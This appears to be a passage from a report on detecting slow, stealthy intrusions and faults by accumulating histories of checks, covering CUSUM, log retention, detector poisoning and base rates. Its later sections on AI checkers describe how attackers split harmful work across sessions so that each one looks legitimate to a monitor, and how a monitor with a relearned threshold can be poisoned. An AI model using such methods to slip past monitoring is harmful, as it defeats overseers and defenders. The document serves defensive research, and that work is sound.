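In *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020) designed two tests for such patterns in the sensors of autonomous vehicles. They were concerned with attacks like one demonstrated earlier, in which false GPS signals slowly led a yacht off its route. The first test ranks the residuals in a window of recent readings by absolute size, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative residuals separately. In a window of 20, each sum should be about 105, with a standard deviation of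 about 27. If every residual is positive, the sums are 210 and 0, each almost four standard deviations from 105.

An intruder could keep these sums equal by alternating regularly between positive and negative errors, so the second test counts how often the readings switch between rising and falling. Too many or too few switches raise an alarm. Both tests need to store a window of past readings, whereas the CUSUM stores a single number. Neither test limits the size of the errors, so Bonczek and colleagues combine them with a detector that does. An intruder can still add errors small and irregular enough to pass all the tests, but has fewer options than before.

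### Password guessing from thousands of addresses

In the experiments above, researchers carried out the attacks themselves. Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, looked for real attacks in login records from 2005 to 2012 at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The records cover more than 2,200 servers and about 4,400 users. Intruders across the internet constantly try to guess passwords for servers like these.

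Fast password guessing is easy to find. Javed and Paxson first removed every address that failed to log in to one server 20 times within an hour without ever succeeding. An address can stay below that threshold with 19 failures per server per hour, or 456 a day, so a thousand addresses could make 456,000 guesses a day at a single server without being removed.

To find what remained, Javed and Paxson ignored where the attempts came from. They divided all the laboratory's password logins into batches of 100, about five batches a day, and counted the failures in each. Legitimate users forget or mistype their passwords, so a normal batch had seven failures on average, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If each login had failed independently with the same probability, the standard deviation would have been about 2.6. It was higher because some users make more mistakes than others, and someone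 who has forgotten a password is likely to fail several times in a row.

They then ran a CUSUM on these counts, designed to detect ten extra failures per batch. They calculated that it would take five batches on average, or about one day, to detect such an increase. A 3σ limit on single batches would be about 20 failures, and a batch with ten extra failures averages 17, so most batches in such an attack would pass.

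The CUSUM flagged many periods in which a single address was responsible, and Javed and Paxson excluded these. That left 99 periods of apparently coordinated guessing, nine of which they judged to be false alarms. The longest attack lasted about a month and a half. In total, 9,306 addresses took part in the attacks, and two of them broke in. According to Javed and Paxson, a detector that examined each address separately would have missed all of these attacks. About half of the large ones also hit other sites, while some targeted only the laboratory.

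The CUSUM detects when an attack happens but doesn't identify the attackers, so Javed and Paxson used a longer record to identify them. They treated an address's failed logins as ordinary mistakes if it had previously logged in successfully with the same username. This removed about 100 address-username pairs on an average day with an attack. They then looked, partly by hand, for addresses that tried the same usernames or servers. Their procedure classified 37 harmless addresses as attackers.

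These results are strong evidence that slow, coordinated guessing happens and that adding up attempts across addresses can find it. They don't show what share of attacks the method finds, because nobody has a complete list of attacks. The number of misclassified addresses is also uncertain. Javed and Paxson mostly counted an address as hostile if it never logged in successfully during or after the attack, so they may have included a few legitimate users who gave up.

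The CUSUM also raised more false alarms than expected from the model. The chosen threshold should produce one false alarm in 3,720 batches. At five batches a day, that is one every two years, or about four in the whole period. (Javed and Paxson say two a year, which does not match their other figures.) The CUSUM raised 12 when they ran it on records after removing the attackers as well as they could.

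Javed and Paxson estimate that an intruder could still make up to 45 guesses a day without detection. For a long campaign the limit is probably nearer 25, because k is five failures per batch and anything above that keeps adding to the total. Both figures cover the whole laboratory, yet they are far below the 456 guesses a day that the first rule allows a single address at a single server.

An attacker guessing at this pace is unlikely to find a good password but could soon find a bad one. At 45 guesses a day, trying every combination of eight lower-case letters would take about 13 million years, but trying the 1,000 most common passwords on one account would take 22 days. The laboratory could remove most of this weakness without any detector by rejecting common passwords.

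Later work has looked for evidence other than the number of failures. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr (2019) observe that an intruder with many addresses will probably run the same software on all of them. A server that recognises this software can connect addresses that each made only one or two attempts.

### Connecting ordinary-looking actions

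Javed and Paxson excluded logins with stolen passwords from their study. Such a login succeeds the first time, so it adds nothing to the count of failures. If it comes from the owner's computer, the record of past successful logins makes it look more trustworthy. Detecting it requires other evidence, often weak and from several places.

*Detecting stealthy attacks* (Kalutarage, Shaikh and colleagues, 2015) proposes keeping a suspicion score for each machine on a network. In each short period, a program uses Bayes' rule to combine different kinds of evidence, such as unusual connections or large uploads, into a probability that an intruder controls the machine, then adds that probability to the machine's score. Suppose the program starts each hour with a probability of 1%, and the hour's evidence is twice as likely to appear if an intruder controls the machine as if an ordinary user does.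 The probability rises only to about 2%, which would not justify an alarm. After 1,000 such hours, the machine's score is about 20, compared with 10 for a machine with neutral evidence.

The program compares each machine with similar ones, as Perseus does with disk drives, so it would miss an intruder who controlled most of the group. Kalutarage and colleagues chose a single score because most systems cannot store enough detail to follow an attack for months. They report that the method still worked when it examined only 10–20% of the traffic. The result depends heavily on the probabilities people assign to each kind of evidence and on the assumption that the kinds are independent.

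A single score loses the links between events, which may be the only unusual thing about an intrusion. In an office, browsers save files, people open programs, and programs read customer lists and connect to outside addresses many times a day. Much less often, a program that a browser saved three weeks earlier both reads a customer list and connects to an outside address.

UNICORN, a detector that Xueyuan Han and colleagues presented in 2020, keeps track of such connections. It uses a graph of which programs, files and network connections affected which others. The full graph soon becomes too large to compare, so UNICORN repeatedly condenses it into a fixed-size summary and checks whether the sequence of summaries resembles those recorded during normal operation. Han and colleagues tested it on staged attacks. The results show that the approach can work, but they are weaker evidence of how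 many false alarms an ordinary office would get.

UNICORN builds a model of normal behavior during a training period and then stops updating it, so it compares a long record with a fixed reference. After legitimate changes, such as new software, someone has to retrain the model and be sure no intruder is already present.

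## What a history needs before it can reveal anything

The detector UNICORN can connect today's upload of a customer list with a program that a browser saved three weeks ago only if it was running on that computer when the browser saved the program and has kept the information since. Its model of normal behaviour must not already include the intruder's activity, and someone must have time to investigate its alarms.

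Any history of checks depends on coverage, retention, a trustworthy reference and a manageable number of alarms. Step 2 of the argument for keeping a history is that harmful changes show up in many checks taken together, which requires all four.

### Coverage

Security companies call the time between an intruder's entry and detection the *dwell time*. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, publishes widely used figures on it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired under false identities.

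These figures come from break-ins that Mandiant investigated, which are not a random sample. They leave out undiscovered intrusions and victims who hired another company or none. The median also depends on the mix of cases, so it can rise or fall without anyone getting worse or better at detecting a given kind of intruder. Ransomware attackers, for example, want their victims to know about them, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) found that in 44% of ransomware cases the attackers told the victim. TechTarget's *News brief* puts the median of 15 years ago at 416 days, and attributes the long fall since then partly to better monitoring and partly to attacks such as ransomware. Mandiant attributes the recent rise largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases.

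A median also doesn't reflect how long the longest cases lasted. If the longest 30 of 100 intrusions had each lasted ten years instead of one, the median would be the same.

Kutscher points to a gap in what companies monitor. Laptops and servers usually run *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software, which records what programs do and looks for signs of an attack. Routers and the devices through which staff connect from home typically cannot run it, and espionage groups deliberately target them. If a router sends no logs, the company has no history of it to compare, however long its retention period.

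Gaps like this matter more against intruders than against faults. If monitoring covers 95% of a company's machines and faults occur at random, it covers about 95% of the faults. But an intruder who knows which machines are unmonitored can use those instead.

Companies that detected an intrusion themselves did so in about nine days, compared with a median of 25 days when an outsider told them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). This is weak evidence that coverage shortens dwell time, because the intrusions companies find themselves may be easier to find.

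The security company Sygnia described a far longer intrusion in June 2026. A China-linked group that Sygnia calls Velvet Ant spent nearly a decade inside an unnamed organisation's network, according to Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years*. The group had replaced PAM modules, which check passwords on Linux servers, and the OpenSSH programs that handle remote logins. The replacements behaved normally for legitimate users, but some accepted a secret password and some copied other people's passwords into a hidden file.

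A longer history of logins would probably not have exposed the group. Sygnia found that the altered components produced no anomalous log entries, so even ten years of entries contained almost no evidence to add up. The organisation needed to compare the login programs with clean copies. A program can do this by computing each file's *hash*, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if even one byte of the file does. With the correct fingerprints, one memoryless check could have found the altered files in any year. The Hacker News (2026) recommends comparing these programs with known-good copies, "because nothing will flag them for you".

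A record of past fingerprints would have been a worse tool, because it would have revealed the replacement only if the record began before the intruders arrived. If it began a year later, its first entry would have been the altered file's fingerprint, and every later check would have matched until the group changed the file again.

Clean copies were hard to get in this network. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* that the servers ran several versions of Linux, each with its own correct files, and that most had no internet connection for downloading them. The investigators had to match replacements to each machine and test them in a laboratory first, because a wrong file could lock the administrators out.

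The 2016 date comes partly from the intruders' own logs. An older version of their software recorded the passwords and commands it captured, and these records helped the investigators trace the activity back to that year. The logs are good evidence of an early entry, but not that the group was active the whole time. The account also rests on a single investigation of a victim that Sygnia does not name, so outsiders cannot check it.

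Coverage can also fail when something begins and ends between two checks. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes break-ins at American law firms, technology companies and other organisations by a group with suspected links to China. The group kept its access through a hidden program called BRICKSTORM. In at least two cases, the intruders copied entire virtual servers that held important data such as passwords. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them did not run.

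In a log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, one such copy existed for 24 minutes, from 3:42 to 4:06 in the morning. A program that listed all virtual machines once a day at a random moment would have a 1.6% chance of including that copy. But the management server logged both the copying and the deletion. Because the log covered the hours between runs, a daily task that read it could have found both events without any results from earlier days.

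When an appliance cannot run EDR software, logs from its firewall and the servers it logs in to can sometimes fill the gap. Yoder and colleagues advise first listing every appliance, including those that someone meant to switch off years ago. They then advise checking the firewall and server logs for appliances that contact unfamiliar internet addresses or log in to Windows machines, because healthy ones rarely do either. Mandiant recommends regularly testing whether important machines produce the data that the security team expects. A bounded task can do this by checking when each machine on the list last sent a log entry.

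### Retention

The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average, but the standard policy is to keep logs for 90 days. In many cases the logs from the time of entry no longer existed when the investigation began, and Yoder and colleagues consistently struggled to establish how the intruders had got in.

The full distribution of dwell times is not reported, but an exponential distribution with the same mean gives a rough estimate of how much a longer retention period would help.

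| Retention period | Share of intrusions whose entry is still in the logs |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 20% |
| 180 days | 37% |
| 1 year | 60% |
| 2 years | 84% |
| 3 years | 94% |

Even a retention period about as long as the average dwell time would lose the entry in more than a third of cases, because some intrusions last much longer than average.

Investigators could not reconstruct the entry because the logs were missing, but that does not explain why nobody noticed the intruders during those 393 days. Many of the affected appliances sent nothing to the company's central logs, so keeping those logs longer would not have led to earlier detection.

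The most effective way to find BRICKSTORM on an appliance was a check without memory. Yoder and colleagues searched the files on each machine with YARA rules, which describe patterns of bytes that identify a particular program. But somebody has to know what a program looks like before writing such a rule, and by then the program may be gone. In several cases BRICKSTORM was no longer on the machine, and investigators found it only in old backups. Backups keep files that nobody knew were important at the time, so a new check can still examine the system as it was last year.

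Intruders installed one copy of BRICKSTORM after the victim had begun to investigate. It contained a timer that stopped it from contacting its controllers until a set date months later. If the victim had watched the network's traffic closely for only 60 days after the clean-up, that copy could have made no suspicious connections in that time.

Keeping daily readings for four times as long makes it possible to detect a slow drift about one-eighth as fast. By the formula used earlier for bearing wear, a drift must exceed about 0.012σ a day to differ from zero by three standard errors in 90 daily readings, but only about 0.0015σ a day in 365. For the web server, whose σ is 500 failures, the smallest detectable drift falls from about six extra failures a day to less than one.

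The team can get this benefit without keeping every daily count. If it reduces 360 daily counts to twelve monthly averages, the standard error of the rate grows by less than 1%. A company that deletes its detailed logs after 90 days could keep one line a month for each server and follow slow drift for decades. The averages would not show which address first logged in with a stolen password, so the right retention period depends on what someone will later need to find out.

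Intruders also shorten the record. Mandiant reports that some wipe logs and disguise when they changed files. It advises companies to send logs to a central store immediately, before an intruder on the machine can delete them, and to set an alarm for any machine whose logs unexpectedly stop.

### A reference that has not absorbed the fault

Even a complete record that goes back years must be compared with a reference. A rolling reference moves along with a slow change, as it did when the logout time doubled in steps of 4%. Detectors that learn what is normal can have a worse problem, because many learn the spread of the measurements as well as their average.

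Suppose the company that raised an alarm when a computer sent 10 MB (3σ) more than usual in a day now relearns the mean and σ at the end of each month from that month's traffic. It sets the new threshold 3σ above the new mean. An intruder who can see the traffic and knows the threshold brings the day's total to just below it every second day and does nothing on the other days. This raises the mean, and alternating between quiet and busy days also raises σ. The threshold is about 22 MB above the original mean in the second month, then 44 MB and 88 MB in the next two, roughly doubling each month.

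If the program relearns its threshold, an intruder can copy the 50 GB customer database in a little over eight months instead of almost 14 years, without ever setting off an alarm. The company could prevent this with a fixed ceiling, for example by requiring a person to approve any threshold above 30 MB. The program would then request approval before the third month.

In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this sort of deliberate manipulation, called *poisoning*, in a detector for large networks. The detector used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in network traffic, and treated any remaining variation as suspicious. If an attacker adds enough irregular traffic along one route while the detector is learning, the detector can come to treat variation on that route as normal. The researchers tested three poisoning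 schemes and showed that attackers could substantially increase their chance of evading detection later. They also developed a defence, so a learned reference can still be useful, but it needs protection against poisoning.

Training data can also be poisoned by accident, because clean network traffic is hard to find. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, cite a day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on which 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 of its addresses. Together they made roughly eight million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. Unless somebody removes such traffic first, the detector learns to treat it as normal.

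One method that Gates and Taylor review tried to obtain clean data automatically by keeping only the kinds of connection that were common on three different days. The implicit assumption was that attacks would not last that long. This may work against a brief attack, but an intruder who has made the same small connection every night for a year would pass easily, because the method selects for persistence.

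References can also be wrong without any intruder, because a team estimates the normal mean and σ from a limited number of measurements. The standard error of the mean is 0.2σ for 25 healthy days (σ/√25) and 0.1σ for 100. The table below shows how errors of this size change the average number of checks between false alarms. The CUSUM figures use Siegmund's approximation with the usual k = 0.5 and h = 5.

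| Error in the reference | Shewhart rule, 3σ | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| none | 370 | 469 |
| mean wrong by 0.1σ | 353 | 351 |
| mean wrong by 0.2σ | 308 | 192 |
| σ estimated 10% too low | 144 | 195 |

An error in the estimated mean harms the CUSUM much more than it harms the Shewhart rule. If the team's estimate is 0.2σ too low, healthy measurements appear 0.2σ too high on average, and the CUSUM adds up this error as it would the effect of a real fault. The team cannot tell from the measurements whether the server is slightly faulty or the reference is slightly wrong. Underestimating σ harms both rules about equally, because it lowers all the thresholds.

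Collecting more healthy data before starting is the obvious remedy, but it delays the start and makes it more likely that drift or an intruder's activity will get into the data. The team can look for a trend in the training data before accepting it, but this won't reveal an intruder who was active at a constant rate from the first day.

### A number of alarms that people can investigate

A 3σ rule raises one false alarm per 370 checks. A company that checks 10,000 items every day, such as computers, accounts or disks, would get about 27 false alarms a day. If each takes 20 minutes to investigate, that is nine hours of work every day.

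Suppose also that an intruder controls one of the 10,000 items, and that the detector is certain to flag it. The chance that a given alarm is real follows from Bayes' rule:

P(intruder | alarm) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.0027) ≈ 3.6%.

So even if a detector never missed an intruder, more than 96% of its alarms would be false, because healthy items are so much more common. Stefan Axelsson made this *base-rate* argument about intrusion detection in 2000. Reducing false alarms is therefore often worth more than catching a larger share of intruders. If a detector catches half the intruders, improving it to catch all of them raises the share of alarms that are real from 1.8% to 3.6%. Then cutting its false alarms by a factor of ten raises the share to 27%.

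Gates and Taylor complain that researchers had largely ignored the problem of false alarms. One detector in their review found 99% of attacks in its training data with a false-alarm rate of 4%. On the test data, the false-alarm rate at its best setting was 14%. They note that even a 1% rate can mean thousands of false alarms a day on a busy network. Another detector, limited to ten false alarms a day, found 64% of the attacks in simulated traffic and 40% of a small number of known attacks on a real university network.

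Many alarms also flag activity that is unusual but irrelevant to security. Gates and Taylor cite a study that sorted unusual network traffic into eight classes, only four of which were possibly malicious. The rest were events such as equipment failures and sudden rushes of ordinary visitors. A longer record would make it clearer that these events were unusual, but they would still not be attacks.

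A record of earlier alarms can help with the base-rate problem. If the perfect detector flags the same computer on two days, and false alarms on different days are independent, the chance that the alarms are real rises from 3.6% after the first to 93% after the second. Independence is doubtful, however, because a harmless cause such as a new backup program may trigger an alarm every night. The large increase also depends on the detector always flagging the intruder. If the intruder shifts the measurement by just 1σ, a 3σ rule flags it on one day in 44. One alarm then raises the probability of an intruder from 0.01% to 0.08%, and a second raises it to only 0.7%.

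Adding up the measurements themselves works better against such a small shift. If the company will tolerate one false alarm every ten days across all 10,000 items, each item may have one every 100,000 days. To meet that limit, the 3σ rule's thresholds must move out to about 4.4σ, and the rule then takes an average of about 3,200 days, or almost nine years, to detect a 1σ shift. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h at about 10.3 meets the same limit and, by Siegmund's approximation, detects the shift in 21 days.

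That advantage depends on an accurate reference. If the reference mean for every item is wrong by 0.2σ, the interval between false alarms for each item falls from 100,000 days to about 5,500, and the company gets 1.8 false alarms a day instead of one every ten days. The team can notice this quickly, because it should see only about ten false alarms in 100 days. If it sees 180, it has good reason to suspect its estimates or its assumptions about the noise.

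Frequent alarms also make other advice harder to follow. Mandiant tells companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, because the group that breaks in may be working for a second, more dangerous one. In the 2025 cases where such a hand-off happened, it came a median of 22 seconds after the break-in. A team with 27 false alarms a day can hardly treat each as an emergency. Mandiant also recommends reviewing related events together rather than one alert at a time.

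A defender who met all four conditions would still miss some activity. Boulat Bash, Dennis Goeckel and Don Towsley proved in 2013 that the amount of information a sender can hide on a noisy channel grows only with the square root of the number of transmissions. Hiding twice as much therefore takes about four times as many transmissions.

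## Tests of AI checkers with and without a record of earlier work

A CUSUM adds each new measurement to its old total by the same formula at every check. A large language model reads the text it is given, called its *context*, and writes an answer, with no fixed rule for combining the record with the new measurement. How much a record helps therefore depends on how well the model reads it, which can only be measured by experiment.

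A model that checks a system normally starts each run with a fresh context. Its training covers general facts, such as how web servers tend to fail, but not what the server it is checking did last Tuesday. The check is memoryless unless a person or a program adds information about earlier runs to the new context.

Many current AI agents that repair software keep no memory of earlier incidents, according to *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). An agent here is a language model that can run commands and read the results. An alert starts the agent, which investigates the fault and tries to repair it, and the system then discards the context. Li and colleagues compare each agent to an engineer hired for a single incident.

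### Checking each property with two tools

Within a run, an agent without long-term memory still has the results of its earlier commands in its context. RIVA, which Abuzakuk and colleagues built to detect configuration drift, relies on these results to deal with tools that fail silently. If a command for reading logs fails and returns nothing, for example, an agent may wrongly conclude that there were no errors.

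One agent in RIVA decides which property of the system to check, and another writes and runs the commands. They share a list of results. RIVA can reach a conclusion about a property only after testing it with a set number of different tools, normally two. For example, it might check whether a machine is reachable by pinging it and also sending it a message.

Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA in AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research environment that sets up cloud applications and introduces faults. The agents had to detect a fault, locate it or explain its cause in at most 45 steps. A single agent using the same model, gpt-oss-120b, attempted the same tasks for comparison. In some runs, one tool returned empty text instead of data.

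| Set-up | All tools work | Log tool returns nothing | Metrics tool returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one tool per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two tools per property | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three tools per property | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the gain with working tools to the division of labour between the two agents. But RIVA with one tool per property has the same division of labour and does no better than the single agent, so the second tool, which checks the same property in a different way, probably matters more. RIVA fails completely when it requires three tools per property, because AIOpsLab doesn't offer enough ways to check each one and the agents keep looking for another until they run out of steps.

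The exact percentages are uncertain, since each task ran only five times. RIVA scored higher with a broken tool than with all tools working, which may be due to chance. The single agent also detected more faults when the log tool returned nothing, 62.5% instead of 50%. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest that the long logs distracted the agent, and that without them it went straight to the shorter, more useful metrics.

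RIVA's list of results covers only the current run, so the experiment does not test whether results from earlier runs would help. Even within a run, the list leaves out any searches the second agent makes for the correct name of a service, so the agent may have to repeat them for the next command. Abuzakuk and colleagues think this partly explains why broken tools still reduced RIVA's success at locating faults from 40% to 20%.

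### Lessons from earlier repairs

Yang and colleagues compared agents with and without a record of earlier runs. The agents update a system's declaration to include changes that engineers made without declaring them. The test had 372 cases from five Terraform projects, which each had between 47 and 1,930 resources, such as machines and networks. In each case, the agent received a log of the changes and the outdated files. An answer counted as correct if Terraform found no difference between it and the known right result.

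All three set-ups used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last column gives the average number of *tokens* (words or parts of words) the model processed per case.

| Set-up | Correct at first attempt | Correct within three attempts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose agent | 49% | 71% | 690,000 |
| Specialised agent without a record | 76% | 95% | 400,000 |
| Specialised agent with a record | 80% | 97% | 470,000 |

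The record is a text file for each project where the agent can note what it learned from a successful repair. One entry is a warning that Terraform and the cloud provider use different names for the setting that turns off a certain kind of rule. Such lessons help with the next repair, but they would not reveal slow drift because they contain no past measurements.

The benefit of the record was small and uneven. With it, the share of correct first attempts rose from 70% to 84% in one project but fell from 70% to 65% in another. In three of the five projects, results varied more from run to run with the record than without it, although Yang and colleagues conclude that the record made results more consistent.

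Information about the present state helped much more than the record did. In a project with 61 cases, removing the record reduced success within three attempts from 98% to 93%, a difference of about three cases. Removing a tool that lists how the cloud currently differs from the files, and needs no history to do so, reduced it to 60%.

Li and colleagues found a larger benefit from experience when the same faults returned. After resolving an incident, their system writes repair instructions, called a *playbook*, and a small program, called a *detector*, that flags when the playbook may apply. In tests on 11 applications, this memory cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52%. This gain is plausible, since they cite a Google estimate that a good playbook makes human engineers about three times as fast. However, they generated the recurring faults as variants of known ones, and the benefit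 in ordinary use would depend on how often faults recur.

A detector can be memoryless. Li and colleagues give the example of a check for programs that refer to a missing configuration object. It needs only the system's current state, although experience of past incidents went into writing it. The system also has general health checks based on a person's description of a healthy application. The agent that repairs faults cannot redefine these checks, so it can't pass a faulty application by lowering the standard.

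In all these maintenance tests, the fault or change was already present when the agent began, so the tests don't show whether a model could notice a slow trend in months of readings. A model may not need this ability, because it could run a CUSUM or a trend test as an ordinary program and read the result.

### Harm spread across many sessions

Some of the evidence on security comes from a real case, reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2025, the company detected a group, which it describes as Chinese state-sponsored, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. A handful of the attacks succeeded. The group had divided the work into tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", so a monitor that judged one task at a time would have had little to flag.

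Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack" but does not say which signals revealed it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic combined evidence from separate sessions. Claude carried out several operations a second at the attack's peak, so this was not a slow intrusion. The case therefore supports comparing many sessions with one another but is weak evidence for keeping years of records. The account also comes from the company whose model the group misused, and outsiders cannot check most of it.

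Brown and colleagues measured how much it helps to link conversations by comparing two monitors that used the same model, gpt-4.1-mini, and the same definition of harmful activity. One judged each conversation separately. The other also grouped related conversations from different accounts and had the model review a group once enough suspicion had built up.

The researchers placed 50 attacks in simulated traffic from ordinary users. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. A false positive was an ordinary conversation in which the monitor refused something.

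| Ordinary traffic, relative to harmful traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | separate sessions | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | linked sessions | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | separate sessions | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | linked sessions | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | separate sessions | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | linked sessions | 85.0% | 4.30% |

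With 100 times as much ordinary traffic and the same number of false positives, linking sessions caught about five more of the 50 attacks than not linking them. At an 85% catch rate, it produced fewer than half as many false positives. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Reviews of whole groups were rare, so about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows very large. They conclude that linking sessions helps but does not solve the problem. The narrowing is hard to see in the table because the false-positive rates differ between the two levels of traffic. A large AI service probably has far more than 100 ordinary conversations for each harmful one, so the advantage there could be smaller than in the experiment.

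False positives would also be a problem at that scale, since a 1.47% rate means refusing something in 147,000 of every ten million ordinary conversations. The experiment counted security-training exercises as harmful, so these rates might differ for real crimes.

When people tested the monitor's defences, it flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions. As a single conversation grew longer, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then stopped increasing.

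### A stored history and a usable one

The monitor that links sessions shows the model only a selection of earlier conversations. In the theory of change detection, the best rule with access to more measurements can never do worse than the best rule with fewer, because it can ignore the extra ones. A language model shown more conversations is not guaranteed to do as well as one shown fewer. A history is *stored* if a later check can read it, and *usable* if the checker can draw the right conclusion from it.

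*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this difference with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which looked for attacks in three ways. In the first, it read each session separately and raised an alarm if any looked harmful. In the second, it read the full log of all sessions at once. In the third, it read a record of at most 50 items, which a program chose largely by how unusual each message was.

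The tests used two sets of scenarios, each with 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases. Half of the harmless cases resembled attacks. The harmless cases were the same in both sets, so the table gives one count of false alarms.

| What the model read | Attacks found, easier set | Attacks found, harder set | False alarms in 28 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 |
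| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| The selected record | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

The model got a perfect score on the easier set when it read sessions separately, but that score is less impressive because it also raised an alarm in 12 of the 28 harmless cases. The drop to 14 on the harder set was expected, since Azarafrooz designed that set to be difficult for a model that reads sessions separately. More surprisingly, the model also lost almost half of its detections on the harder set when it had the full log.

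Missing data cannot explain that loss, because the model received every log in full. The longest log took up 14.8% of the model's *context window*, the most text it can take in at once. In six attacks on the harder set, the model raised an alarm when it read the sessions separately but not when it read the full log, which contained the same sessions. In five other attacks, it raised an alarm only when it read the full log.

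Azarafrooz's explanation is that ordinary messages dilute the evidence. A log with a few suspicious sessions among dozens of ordinary ones looks like routine work with some irregularities, and the model has to give one verdict on the whole log. A thirty-day average hides a single bad day in much the same way. The selected record reduces dilution by leaving out most of the ordinary messages.

The evidence that the selected record works better than the full log is suggestive but not conclusive. On the harder set, the model found seven attacks with the selected record that it missed with the full log, and missed one that it found with the full log. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The model also received different instructions with the selected record, so the selection may not be the only cause of the improvement.

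The study has other limits, most of which Azarafrooz acknowledges. Each set has only 54 scenarios, all artificial. The models all come from one family, Claude, and better instructions might have improved any of the three methods. Azarafrooz is also the only author and works for a security company, Intrinsec AI, so a replication by an independent group with other models would be valuable. The results show that a model can be given all the evidence and still miss an attack, but not how often this would happen in real use.

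Full logs also become too long for the model's context window. The logs for all 54 scenarios in one set total about 2.8 million tokens, and the window holds one million, so a model that had to reread every earlier log would run out of room about a third of the way through the set. The selected record never exceeds 50 items.

Maintenance agents also have trouble with large amounts of raw data. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Terraform's output exceeded the general-purpose agent's context window, and the system lost useful details when it summarised the output. In a separate test, the researchers had a model label 190 changes to a cloud system. Its accuracy fell sharply when it received more than 140 at once, and they settled on batches of 40. *OpsAgent* (2025) reports that agents diagnosed faults less well from raw monitoring data than from written descriptions of it. *Incident Memory*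 (2026) proposes reducing the logs of past incidents to one sequence of repair steps for each type of failure.

Each of these methods requires someone to decide in advance what a later reader will need. For example, the program that Yang and colleagues use to shorten logs cancels events that undo each other, such as attaching a disk to a machine and later detaching it. This is sensible for updating a declaration, since the system ends up as it began. But if someone attached the disk with the customer database to another machine for twenty minutes and copied it, a security check of the shortened log alone could not find this. The company would need to keep the original log and select from it differently for security.

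## Whether tracking history requires a standing process

Two short programs and a file were enough to track the web server's growing fault, so step 5 of the argument, that the work needs a standing process, is false in that case. A fuller test compares several designs on the same fault with the same measurements, so any difference in speed comes from the design.

### Five designs and one fault

The fault causes 250 extra failed requests a day on the server, a constant shift of 0.5σ. Each design gets one count of failures a day. The noise is independent from day to day, and the team knows the healthy mean and σ.

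- A memoryless check compares today's count with limits 3σ above and below the mean.
- A check with a running total reads yesterday's CUSUM totals from a file, adds today's evidence, saves the new totals and exits.
- Memoryless checks save their counts, and a separate bounded task, the trend review, reads the saved counts on a schedule.
- A standing accumulator runs without end and keeps the CUSUM totals in its own memory. It can raise an alarm and do nothing else.
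- A standing agent does the same sums, and can also restart the server, change its settings and choose what to measure next.

By the average run lengths given earlier, the memoryless check takes 155 days to raise an alarm and the check with a running total takes 38. The accumulator and the agent also take 38 days, because they add up the same counts with the same formula. The total is the same whether it is kept overnight in a file or in the memory of a running program.

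Suppose the trend review runs every 36 days and averages the last 36 counts. An average of n independent counts has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so a limit set three standard deviations above the mean is 3σ/√n above it, or 0.5σ for n = 36. If the fault raises the mean by 0.5σ, each review has only a 50% chance of catching it, even once all 36 counts come from after the fault began.

The schedule adds to the delay. A fault can begin at any point between two reviews, so the next review comes 18.5 days later on average, when many of its 36 counts are still healthy ones. That review catches the fault only 14% of the time. If it misses, the team waits for two more reviews on average, or 72 days. The mean delay is therefore

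18.5 + 0.86 × 72 ≈ 80 days.

This is about half the memoryless check's delay and twice the CUSUM's. But the review raises far fewer false alarms, about one in 36 years. If the team lowers the limit from 0.5σ to about 0.29σ, the review has a false alarm every 465 days, like the CUSUM. It then catches the fault 89% of the time once its window is full, and the mean delay falls to 41 days.

The review could also run the CUSUM over the saved counts. The total would pass its threshold on the same day as before, but the alarm would come only at the next review. That delay averages three days with weekly reviews and 14.5 days with reviews every 30 days. The table below includes the weekly version, leaving out alarms from the daily checks.

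| Design | Average days to alarm | Average days between false alarms | Extra failed requests before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless check | 155 | 370 | 39,000 |
| Check with a running total | 38 | 465 | 9,500 |
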